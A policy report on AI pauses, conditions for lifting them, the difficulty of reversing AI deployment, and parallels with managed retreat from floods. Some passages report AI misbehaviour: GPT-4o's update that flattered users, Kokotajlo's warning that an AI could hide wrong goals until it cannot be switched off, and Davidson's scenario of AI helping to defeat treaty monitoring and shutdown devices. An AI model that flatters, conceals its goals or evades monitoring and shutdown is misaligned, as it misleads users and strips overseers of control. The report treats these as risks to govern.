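A narrower approach is to set technical milestones, rather like a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Finke describes three kinds:

- **Proof.** Researchers extract the algorithms from a trained model and prove that they meet a safety requirement. AI's recent progress in mathematics may help with the proofs, but people would still have to state the requirement correctly, and many developers doubt that the method can work for advanced systems.
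- **Resistance to attack.** Paid testers spend a fixed amount of time trying to make a model produce harmful output, and fail.
- **Understanding.** Researchers list the concepts a model uses in its internal calculations and show that these explain its output.

The wording of a milestone can determine whether a system meets it. In one experiment, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to ten questions. Many succeeded on some of the questions, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The system would have passed a milestone based on the first trial but failed one based on the second.

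Governments could also require each other to publish plans for handling mass unemployment or international crises. Inspectors can easily confirm that a plan exists, but not that it would work.

The remaining options rely on indirect signs of safety. Few accidents during a pause would be mildly reassuring, but the systems allowed then would be weaker than those that followed. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause incidents deliberately. Finke cites a count of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors. Members could instead wait until they had created a single global AI project, which would remove much of the pressure to race. That project would still have to decide when its work was safe, and any country whose participation was essential could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

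### Five years to write the conditions

Nobody can yet write an accurate condition for ending a pause, so Finke recommends that a new organisation do it. Limits would apply from the first day and last five years. During that time, the organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the members' acceptance. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

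The Vienna Convention on ozone is the closest precedent. In 1985 its members committed mainly to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement would have to impose limits before the research, because AI could advance too far during two years of study.

Requiring the members' approval makes it harder for any one party to judge its own readiness, as OpenAI did when it set the conditions for restarting its training. But it gives a great deal of power to whoever benefits if talks fail. Under Finke's plan the agreement would presumably lapse if members could not even agree to extend it, so developers who wanted to resume would only have to persuade one government to hold out. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries, 33 states in all. If each were 98% likely to support an extension, independently of the others, the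 chance that all of them did would be

0.98^33 ≈ 51%

Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide, which would reduce this problem. A deadline can still encourage brinkmanship. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 only days before it was due to expire.

MIRI's draft has the opposite bias. The halt has no end date, and major changes require consensus on the Executive Council. This protects it from short-term pressure, but also lets the United States or China alone prolong the halt indefinitely. A government might do so because it still feared AI or because the halt preserved its lead. Members could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance that the cap would rise by one small step if talks failed.

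### Loosening in steps

Finke expects members to raise the cap gradually. A sudden release would let developers move straight to models far larger than any they had tested. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, five years of growth would leave

2.6^5 ≈ 119

times as much of it. Raising the cap threefold every six months would spread a rise of that size over five steps and two years. Researchers could test the models from each step before anyone trained larger ones, and could stop if they found a problem.

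Gan's model gives a rough idea of the benefit. It separates the danger of using a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The training danger depends on how much capability increases, and in the model six months of safety research cuts it to about 60% of its earlier level. If members divide the increase into five equal parts, six months apart, the total training danger compared with a sudden release is

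(1 + 0.60 + 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.13) / 5 = 0.46

The steps cut the danger by slightly more than half. The real benefit could be smaller, because Gan chose the speed of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgments. Moving in steps also means using each new model for longer.

Because a fixed cap on training runs weakens as algorithms improve, members might even have to lower it to keep AI from becoming more capable. MIRI's draft allows for this. Its technical body would test newly trained models and could adjust the details of the limits unless the Executive Council vetoed the change. Members wouldn't need conditions for relaxing the limits if they banned particular abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, rather than large training runs. But developers don't yet have tests for such abilities that a determined cheat couldn't fool.

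Each step also gives members something new to argue about, and some steps are hard to reverse. Governments can lower a cap again, but they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. It would therefore be safer to let developers train and test larger models at each step well before allowing them to publish the weights.

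## Undoing what has already been built

A pause leaves existing AI in use. If one of those systems later proved dangerous, or if a pause agreement collapsed, someone would have to remove what people had already built. Some of this would be much harder than the rest. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in about a day, but nobody knows how a society would take back control of political decisions it had handed over to AI.

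### Models on their makers' servers

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

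This reversal was technically simple, because OpenAI still had the old version and nobody else could run the new one. Noticing the problem was harder, because the update had done well in OpenAI's tests and the few users who tried it beforehand liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

A more serious fault could stay hidden for longer. Daniel Kokotajlo warns in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to. By then its maker might be unable to switch it off.

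OpenAI met a different obstacle, anger from many users, when it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said, in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, that the old model had helped with anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it had returned by the middle of the next week, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports.

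OpenAI took another six months to retire the model. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). By then the company had made its newer models friendlier, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Users revolted a second time, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Developers could still build products on GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

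People had used the April update for only a few days, but they had used GPT-4o for 15 months and some had grown attached to it. In August OpenAI also offered those users a more capable model as a replacement. A government that withdrew a dangerous capability would usually have no better replacement, so it should expect more resistance than OpenAI met.

### Weights that other people hold

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, because the weights are a file and each copy works without any contact with the developer. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the model and building on it.

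Governments could still make a published model harder to get and use. They could order the main download sites to remove it and punish companies that offered it to customers. This would work best against the largest models, which need expensive servers. It would do little to stop people from running smaller models on home computers or using copies they had already saved. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which is one reason Plan A would keep frontier weights private.

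A published model normally becomes less important as better ones overtake it, but a pause or reversal would stop that. Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed ones on sale. If every company withdrew its closed models tomorrow, anyone with enough chips could still run a model almost as good. To return the world to the AI of 2024, for example, governments would also have to suppress two years of published models.

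### Methods that people know

Even if somebody managed to delete every copy of a model, people would still know how to make another. Societies do sometimes lose technical knowledge. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records and most of the staff who had made it were gone. But AI methods are much harder to lose, since thousands of researchers have them in papers and working code.

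Rebuilding also gets cheaper. At the rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for chips and algorithms, the cost of training a given model falls 4.5-fold a year. If a government removed a model that had cost $100 million to train, the cost of replacing it would be

- after one year, $100 million / 4.5 ≈ $22 million
- after three years, $100 million / 4.5³ ≈ $1.1 million
- after five years, $100 million / 4.5⁵ ≈ $54,000

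At first only large companies could afford to rebuild the model, but within five years a small business could. If chips stopped getting cheaper but algorithms kept improving, rebuilding it after five years would cost about $410,000, which many organisations could still afford. A government that wanted to prevent the capability from returning would therefore have to hold back progress in both chips and algorithms, or monitor a growing number of people able to rebuild the model.

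### Installed chips

Chips are physically easier to remove than published weights or methods. Most of them sit in large buildings that inspectors can find, they need electricity, and nobody can copy them over the internet. The main obstacle is the money their owners would lose.

The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay in opening a 100-megawatt American data centre would cost more than $500 million over the centre's life, or over 5% of its total value. At the same rate, the delay would cost a one-gigawatt centre about $5 billion. Switching off a running centre would probably cost at least as much per year, because its chips would become outdated while idle.

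Idle chips also leave the compute overhang in place, since the owner can turn them back on. Destroying the chips removes the overhang, but the owner loses the whole investment, and replacing them could take years if the country reversed its decision.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to settle in advance who would destroy the chips. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal between the United States and China broke down, the world should return to roughly where it stood before the deal. Otherwise both countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. The plan therefore proposes destroying data centres built since the deal, and calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Unlike mutual assured AI malfunction, it depends on an agreement.

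The United States and China would each put their new data centres where the other could easily seize or destroy them. America's would be in Mongolia, on China's border, and China's would be in Canada. The host countries would receive payments, jobs and a share of the AI economy. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them encrypted messages. If either country caught the other cheating, it could withhold the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

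Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that a country would detect cheating in time. The compute overhang could shorten an intelligence explosion to days or even hours, so inspectors who needed several days might be too late. The cheater could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work, but he admits this is tricky because engineers need to look for the same flaws to fix them.

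Even after detecting a breach, the rival might not destroy the chips quickly enough. A cheater could secretly disable the shutdown devices, disrupt the rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Forbidding each country from keeping forces near its own centres would help. But the arrangement would be harder to run if a third power, such as Europe, caught up. Some of Europe's data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy some of them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

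Davidson worries most about whether a government would be willing to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Under Plan A, a country enforces the rules by destroying its rival's data centres, so the enforcer also has to fear retaliation. If the United States cheated, China could either race with its data centres intact or start an exchange in which both countries lost theirs.

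China would also be weaker after that exchange. Both countries would keep a protected reserve of chips that matched what they owned before the deal. Plan A projects that the United States will have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the reserves and China only 8%. If China punished an American breach, it would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

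Destroying data centres would not be enough either. A country could soon fill new data centres if it kept its chip factories, and it could rebuild those factories if it kept its robots. Davidson concludes that the factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, and that by then they would make up most of the physical economy. The growth rates in the Plan A scenario show how large the loss could be. If the economy grew by 85% a year for three years after the deal, it would be 1.85³ ≈ 6.3 times its original size. Returning to that original size would mean giving up about 84% of the country's output.

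Withholding the encrypted messages would be a milder first step, because a government could start sending them again. That makes it a more credible threat than bombing, provided the cheater hasn't already disabled the mechanism. Davidson also considers programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. Automating the response would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the economy before anyone could intervene. Automation would also give AI great military power, even though the plan aims to keep AI under human control.

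### Human skills

A country that shut down so much AI would need people to take over the AI's work. Some of the best evidence on whether they still could comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors have used AI to find growths.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 but still did some without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

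Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out several weaknesses. The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this difference makes the result more striking. But the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced growths found per examination also hardly changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

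A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a reversal, because the doctors stopped using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
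|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last. They suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI for other patients, and that the effect could fade once doctors stop using AI. But the trial could have missed a small loss of skill, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and some doctors may have improved through practice.

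Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. Sánchez (2026) reviewed the medical evidence in October, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and classed the loss of unassisted skill as an early signal that rests on a single study, whose results could have other explanations.

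Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. This gap may be overstated, because the researchers excluded weak participants and AI help made it easier to avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, which fixed this flaw and analysed 585 people, the scores were 71% and 77%.

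People who mostly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. The participants chose how to use it, so the comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. A similar limitation applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no sign that using AI harmed later unaided work, and less educated participants did slightly better.

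These studies cover minutes to a few years, and nearly all the doctors had learned their job before they used AI, so they might need little more than some practice to work without it again. The greater danger is that a profession stops training beginners. If careers last 40 years and members' ages are evenly spread, a profession that trains nobody loses a quarter of its skilled members in ten years and half in twenty. Rebuilding it would then take as long as training new people, and few members might remain to teach them.

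### Economic dependence

Businesses also arrange their work around AI, and even a switch to a better model can disrupt them. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to older models for organisations whose work relies on them. Removing AI altogether would mean hiring people, bringing back older software and redesigning the work, probably while many other businesses were trying to do the same.

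A company that gave up AI on its own would lose customers to competitors that kept it, so a law would have to bind all of them. Governments could reduce the disruption by withdrawing AI from one task at a time and giving long notice. Employers could also keep some staff in practice and test them without AI, much as Sánchez recommends measuring how well doctors perform without it.

Reversing AI deployment becomes harder as people give up other ways of earning a living. In the Plan A scenario, most Americans come to live on a public dividend funded by AI. Shutting the AI down would stop both production and the dividend, so even voters who dislike AI might oppose a shutdown.

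### Control over political decisions

Voters can make that choice only if governments still respond to them. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their societies without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI abilities. They called this gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI does the work better, companies that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't, and people earn less and have less bargaining power. A government that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to citizens, while AI-generated content increasingly shapes what citizens believe and want. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. For example, people with less money have less political influence, so they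 find it harder to win laws that would protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become permanent, because people would have to reverse it through the same institutions that had stopped responding to them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account has society sliding into catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. The account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight back, perhaps before the most powerful AI arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who merely expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The path to disempowerment could therefore branch or reverse.

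Recent events partly support Jedlička. In November American voters rejected data centres in dozens of towns. But users of GPT-4o organised to get it back. Jedlička counts emotional attachment among the forces that could change the course of AI, so public pressure could make reversal either easier or harder.

Other critics think power would end up with a few people rather than slip away from humanity as a whole. Shareholders would still own the AI companies and could tell them to change course, and a politician could win votes by promising to end an obviously harmful policy. Defenders of the argument reply that most shareholders already have little idea what their companies do, and that an executive who noticed the harm might be unable to stop while competitors carried on.

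These outcomes differ in whether anyone could still order a reversal. A small group of owners could, though they might not want to. No country has yet lost control of its politics to AI, so there is no precedent for how long recovery would take. Citizens have the best chance of securing a reversal while governments still depend on their work, taxes and votes.

The times and costs below are rough judgments, except for those based on GPT-4o and the Carnegie Endowment's estimate.

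| Layer | Time to reverse | Main cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on its maker's servers | About a day for the GPT-4o update, six months for GPT-4o itself | Angry users and lost sales | The company |
| Released weights | Days to block the main download sites; never for every copy | Policing of websites and home computers | Nobody completely; governments in part |
| Published methods | Decades, if ever | Lost research and constant monitoring | Nearly all governments together, and only in part |
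| Installed chips | Hours to switch off, years to replace if destroyed | Roughly $5 billion for each gigawatt left idle for a year | Owners, governments, or a rival under Plan A |
| Human skills | Weeks or months for trained people, a decade or more for a lost profession | Training and slower work | Employers, schools and professional bodies |
| Economic dependence | Years | Lost output and income | Governments and businesses together |
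| Control over political decisions | Unknown, possibly never | Political conflict | Citizens, while they still have influence |

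## Managed retreat from climate change and how far it compares

Managed retreat is the planned withdrawal of people and assets from places exposed to a hazard. Carbon Brief's *Adapting to climate change through ‘managed retreat’* describes it as "deliberately getting out of the way". Governments already have some experience of it, because rising seas and flooding rivers have forced them to give up land. That experience is a useful guide to how a society might withdraw from AI, though AI differs from the sea in ways that limit the comparison.

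### Retreat and its alternatives

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions slows sea level rise, but a single coastal town's cuts make little difference. Mach and Siders (2021), in *Reframing strategic, managed retreat*, sort the other options into five groups. The town can resist the water with a wall, accommodate it by raising buildings, avoid new construction near the shore, advance by reclaiming land from the sea, or retreat.

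They also distinguish managed retreat from unmanaged retreat, which happens by default when people have no other option. In an unmanaged retreat, families leave one by one as floods ruin their homes or insurance becomes too expensive, and those who can't afford to move stay behind.

Places often combine several options. After the 2011 tsunami, Japan built more than 400 km of sea barriers for at least $8 billion and planned about 145,000 homes outside the danger zone, according to *Large-Scale Managed Retreat and Structural Protection following the 2011 Japan Tsunami* (2019).

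However, defences can make a later retreat harder. *Managed retreat as a response to natural hazard risk* (Hino, Field and Mach, 2017) describes a "levee effect", in which people build more behind a new flood wall and so strengthen the case for maintaining it.

### From flood to cleared land

In the United States, most managed retreat takes place through voluntary buyouts funded by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A typical buyout has six steps:

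1. A flood damages homes, and the president declares a disaster, which usually has to happen before federal money becomes available.
2. The local government proposes homes to buy, and the state applies to FEMA for a grant.
3. FEMA considers the flood risk, the likely future damage and the cost.
4. The local government offers each owner the home's value before the flood, minus any related insurance payment. Owners can refuse, because FEMA's rules forbid compulsory purchase.
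5. The residents leave, and the local government demolishes the house or moves it elsewhere.
6. The land stays open permanently, often as a park or floodplain, and the local government maintains it.

*Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) found that projects under the main grant programme took an average of 5.7 years from the disaster to project close, and some took nearly 17. Owners may receive their money well before a project closes, so these figures overstate the wait for some families.

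### What happened in 27 cases

Hino and colleagues studied 27 cases of managed retreat in 22 countries, in which about 1.3 million people moved over three decades. They sorted the cases by whether the residents had started the move and whether wider society would benefit from it.

| Who started the move | Who benefits | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Residents and wider society | American buyouts after floods | People move, usually tens to hundreds of households at a time |
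| Government | Wider society | De Noordwaard, the Netherlands | The government lowered the dykes to protect towns downstream, and offered 75 households a buyout or a raised house |
| Government | Mainly residents | Five coastal councils in Britain | Households moved, but in several places the costs exceeded the benefits |
| Residents | Mainly residents | Three Alaskan villages | The villages had not found the money to move by 2017 |

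About 1.2 million of the 1.3 million people (92%) moved in 13 compulsory programmes, so most of the evidence that governments can move large populations comes from cases where residents had little choice. Some of those programmes also went badly. Sri Lanka banned rebuilding near the coast after the 2004 tsunami, but some people returned anyway and others waited months or years for permanent housing.

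Small communities that asked for help did worst, because officials judged that moving them cost too much for so few people. The cost of retreat ranged from under $10,000 a person in Fiji to well over $100,000 in the Alaskan villages.

Hino and colleagues found their cases in published documents, so they probably missed many small moves, especially in poorer countries. They could much more easily establish whether people had moved than whether those people were better off.

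### American buyouts

Mach and colleagues examined 43,633 FEMA-funded buyouts between 1989 and 2017. Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi suffered the most flood damage but ranked only 23rd, 18th and 21st among states for buyouts. Counties that ran buyouts were richer and more populous than those that didn't, perhaps because they had more staff to handle applications. But the homes they bought were in their poorer neighbourhoods.

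The newest national evaluation, *Does government-assisted relocation help households* (Young, 2026), reports more than 53,000 buyouts since 1989. Young followed almost 15,000 people whose homes FEMA had approved for purchase and compared them with neighbours who also lived in high-risk flood areas. Within five years, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to have moved and about 13 points more likely to live outside a high-risk area. The second gap shrank to five points after 15 years as more of the neighbours moved away.

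Young's estimate of the programme's value is much lower than earlier ones because many people would have left anyway. LLRX's *FEMA buyouts vs. risky real estate* (2025), by researchers at Rice University, cites savings of $4–6 in future disaster spending for every dollar invested. Young estimates that each dollar brings $1.28 of benefits if the buyouts caused every move, but only 84 cents counting just the people who left high-risk areas because of the buyouts.

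The lower figure may be too pessimistic. The Rice researchers mapped more than 70,000 people who moved away from buyout areas, and about 14 in 15 moved without a buyout. In most of those cases, a buyer or tenant took over the home and its flood risk. If a family in Young's study would have left anyway, somebody else would probably have moved in, so demolishing the house protects that person. Young's estimates also leave out better health and restored wetlands.

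Young found large racial differences in buyouts. They raised the chance of moving by 18.1 percentage points in neighbourhoods where fewer than a fifth of residents were Black, but by 6.3 points where at least half were. The average payment was $93,977 in heavily white areas and $40,583 in heavily Black ones, and the lower payments may leave sellers unable to afford a safer home. An earlier study of nearly 10,000 homeowners, described in The Conversation's *When homes flood, who retreats and to where*, also found that race strongly affected how people retreated.

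Delays in buyouts hurt poorer homeowners most. NRDC's *Going Under* points out that they can rarely afford to wait months or years for an offer while their home may be unfit to live in. Even a legally voluntary buyout can feel forced. *The Impact of Relocation Processes on Populations Facing Socio‐Territorial Inequities* cites studies in which vulnerable residents often felt coerced into accepting.

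Pew Charitable Trusts' *Property Buyouts Can Be an Effective Solution for Flood-Prone Communities* (2022) found that the cost and liability of maintaining cleared land often deter local governments from buyouts. Local governments also depend on federal money, which can stop. Between March and September 2025, governors made 42 applications to the FEMA programme that funds most buyouts, and by mid-September FEMA had approved none.

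### Retreat as a choice

Mach and Siders think these programmes have been too small and too focused on property damage. They want communities to consider retreat early, as one way to reach a future that residents have chosen, instead of treating it as an admission of defeat. For example, a city might clear a few streets to make room for pumps and ponds that protect the rest. They don't claim that retreat is best in any particular place. They argue that even a community that considers retreat and rejects it learns what it most wants to keep and how much it will pay to stay.

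This is more a proposal than a finding, since few places have tried it. But it identifies a real weakness of buyouts. Most begin after a disaster, when residents need somewhere to live immediately and have little time to decide what sort of community they want.

### Mapping retreat onto AI

Several writers have compared AI with climate change. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likens limits on AI's capabilities to cuts in emissions, and changes that reduce the harm AI does to climate adaptation. The legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025) also look to climate policy for lessons in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*. Comparisons with managed retreat are harder to find. The comparison in the table is original and untested, and it separates two possible meanings of "retreating from AI".

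| Part of the comparison | Flood buyout | Society withdraws tasks from AI | Developers withdraw from building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Floods and rising seas | AI that fails, is hacked or pursues the wrong goals | The systems under development |
| Exposed asset | Homes and roads | Hospitals, power grids, public decisions | Potentially everyone |
| Trigger | Usually a flood | A failed test, an accident or a shortage of trained staff | A dangerous test result, a law or a treaty |
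| Who pays | Mostly the federal government | The organisation and its customers | Investors, or taxpayers if governments compensate them |
| Who decides | Owners, local governments and FEMA | Organisations and their regulators | Companies and governments |
| What is left behind | Open land that needs upkeep | Older systems and staff who need practice | Idle chips, published models and known methods |

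### If AI is the rising sea

In the first meaning, AI keeps advancing and society moves its most important activities out of AI's reach. A power company might stop letting AI control its switches, or a government might return decisions about prison sentences to judges. This resembles a buyout because an organisation gives up something useful to reduce its exposure.

Something like the levee effect could plausibly occur with AI. A monitoring system that catches most of an AI's mistakes could encourage a hospital to hand over more tasks, which would make the remaining mistakes more serious and a later withdrawal harder. Risk could also pass to someone else, as it does when a family sells a house that floods. If one bank stopped using AI to approve loans and its customers moved to a bank that still used it, just as many people would depend on AI as before.

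But if people addressed the cause of each, the hazard from AI would stop growing far sooner than the sea would stop rising. Seas will keep rising for centuries after emissions stop. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter by a self-described layperson in climate science, puts the outer limit at hundreds of thousands of years. Frontier AI stops becoming more capable when people stop improving it, unless AI has taken over that work, though existing models would remain and get cheaper to run. Coastal towns have to retreat partly because nobody can now prevent all of the rise. There is less reason to withdraw tasks from AI as a substitute for slowing it, because slowing it is still possible.

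Retreating from AI also differs from retreating from the coast in what people lose by leaving. Rising seas bring coastal families no benefit, but organisations adopt AI because its growing abilities are useful to them, so the pressure to keep using it increases along with the danger.

The biggest difference is that a household can escape flooding by moving inland, but no place is beyond the reach of a global AI risk. Someone who never uses AI could still die from a virus that others designed with it. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* imagines people fleeing a hostile AGI to remote islands and mountains, but adds that a superintelligence would anticipate such resistance. Floods don't adapt to people's attempts to escape them. The comparison therefore works best for local dangers, such as an AI that gives patients the wrong medicine.

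### If developers withdraw

In the second meaning, the developers retreat by stopping work on general systems and using their people and chips for something safer. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* expects companies to respond to limits on computing power by making smaller systems better and more specialised. A buyout could help, because compensation might persuade companies and investors to accept a halt they would otherwise fight.

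However, compensation on this scale would be expensive. FEMA has spent nearly $4 billion on buyouts in its history, about a tenth of the cost of a single one-gigawatt data centre. Governments would also have to decide what an AI company was worth. They can value a flooded house at its price before the flood, but much of a leading laboratory's price reflects the hope that it will build transformative AI, so paying that price would reward investors for the most dangerous plans.

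A partial withdrawal would also achieve much less. After Hurricane Sandy, about 80% of Oakwood Beach in New York accepted buyouts, and those families became safer even though some neighbours stayed. If four out of five leading developers stopped, everyone would still be exposed to whatever the fifth built. The second meaning is therefore closer to cutting emissions than to managed retreat, since it and emissions cuts both act on the source of the danger and depend on what others do. The Montreal Protocol, which had few producers to restrain, is probably a better model than a home buyout.

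Among the 27 cases, the Dutch one in De Noordwaard is the closest match to restraining AI. A small group of households gave something up to protect a much larger population, but only after years of debate and negotiations with each household. AI developers would be harder to persuade, because they are richer and more powerful than those households and can move their work abroad.

Still, managed retreat suggests that a halt would be easier if AI companies stopped together. Hino and colleagues cite research after Hurricane Sandy which found that people's decisions depended more on whether their neighbours were leaving than on their own circumstances. *True Stories of Managed Retreat From Rising Waters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes advantages in moving whole communities together instead of buying scattered homes. AI companies have an even stronger reason to stop together,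 since each fears losing customers to any rival that keeps going.

### Whether there is time to retreat

Officials can plan a retreat from the coast over decades. Suppose a cliff edge moves two metres closer to a house each year and a buyout takes six years. The buyout has to begin while the edge is still at least

2 × 6 = 12 metres

from the house. If erosion speeds up to four metres a year, the distance doubles to 24 metres, and officials who relied on the old rate will start too late.

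AI could speed up far more than that, since an intelligence explosion might be over in weeks. A government that needed six years to withdraw would have to start long before the explosion, while people still disputed the danger.

People can move faster when they agree. After floods in 2011, Australia's Lockyer Valley completed the planning and permits for a relocation in four months instead of the usual two to three years. Even four months could be too slow for an intelligence explosion, so retreat would work only if people had finished it beforehand or could carry it out immediately.

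### Lessons from climate policy

Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids", because the danger could be just as global and irreversible but might arrive within years. Its first lesson comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong action if the damage would be great enough. Like other arguments from small probabilities, this one depends heavily on the action's drawbacks and whether it would work.

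Another lesson is that communities accept large projects more readily if they have a say and receive some of the benefits. According to one report cited in the article, local opposition had stopped or delayed about $156 billion of American data centre investment. Developers could therefore build faster by sharing more of their profits with towns, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI to slow down. The article also recommends investing some of AI's profits in a public fund and preparing for job losses, but warns that American politicians have left many good climate policies unused.

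Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* presents the slow growth of climate cooperation as encouraging. The first World Climate Conference took place in 1979, and countries reached the Paris Agreement 36 years later, in 2015. The Ethics Centre contrasts four decades of climate institutions with a handful of underfunded AI safety institutes. Climate institutions took persistence to build, but there may not be that much time to build similar ones for AI.

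Governments had promised to keep warming well below 2°C and mostly planned for a world in which they succeeded. In *4°C*, the legal scholars Ruhl and Craig (2021) thought warming would probably exceed 3°C this century, and wanted governments to prepare for 4°C by planning for several possible futures, watching for changes and adjusting as they went. By the same reasoning, a government that seeks an AI pause should also plan for the possibility that it fails.

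### A hospital that decides in advance when to withdraw

One tool from coastal planning transfers well to AI. Hino and colleagues suggest that a local government could allow building in a risky area only for the next 20 years, or until the shoreline reaches a certain point. Everyone then knows the condition for leaving before they invest, and officials don't have to win the argument for leaving again during a crisis.

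A hospital could do something similar with a hypothetical AI system that orders medicines, assigns beds and adjusts drug pumps in intensive care. Before switching it on, the hospital would work out how people could do each job without it and agree on four conditions.

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The AI sets a dose outside the limits doctors have approved | Nurses take over every pump immediately |
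| Pharmacists find serious errors in more than 2 of 1,000 sampled orders | The AI may only suggest orders, and a pharmacist approves each one |
| The AI's maker reports a security breach or can't shut the model down | Staff disconnect the AI from all equipment |
| Fewer than 80 nurses can run intensive care without AI | The hospital gives the AI no new tasks and trains more nurses |

The last condition guards against a gradual loss of skills. Suppose the hospital needs 60 such nurses, loses ten a year and takes two years to train replacements. It has to act when the number falls to

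60 + 2 × 10 = 80

If it waited until only 60 nurses were left, it would have 40 by the time the first new ones were ready. The calculation is the same as for the eroding cliff.

Some warnings will be less clear than a forbidden dose. Suppose running without AI for a week does 1 unit of harm by postponing operations, while leaving a hacked system in control would do 50. Withdrawing is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone has hacked the system exceeds 1 / 50, or 2%. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 withdrawals would be unnecessary. Managers who had not agreed to this beforehand would probably start ignoring the alarms after the first few. Regular practice would reduce the harm from each withdrawal. If it halved that harm, the threshold would fall to 1%.

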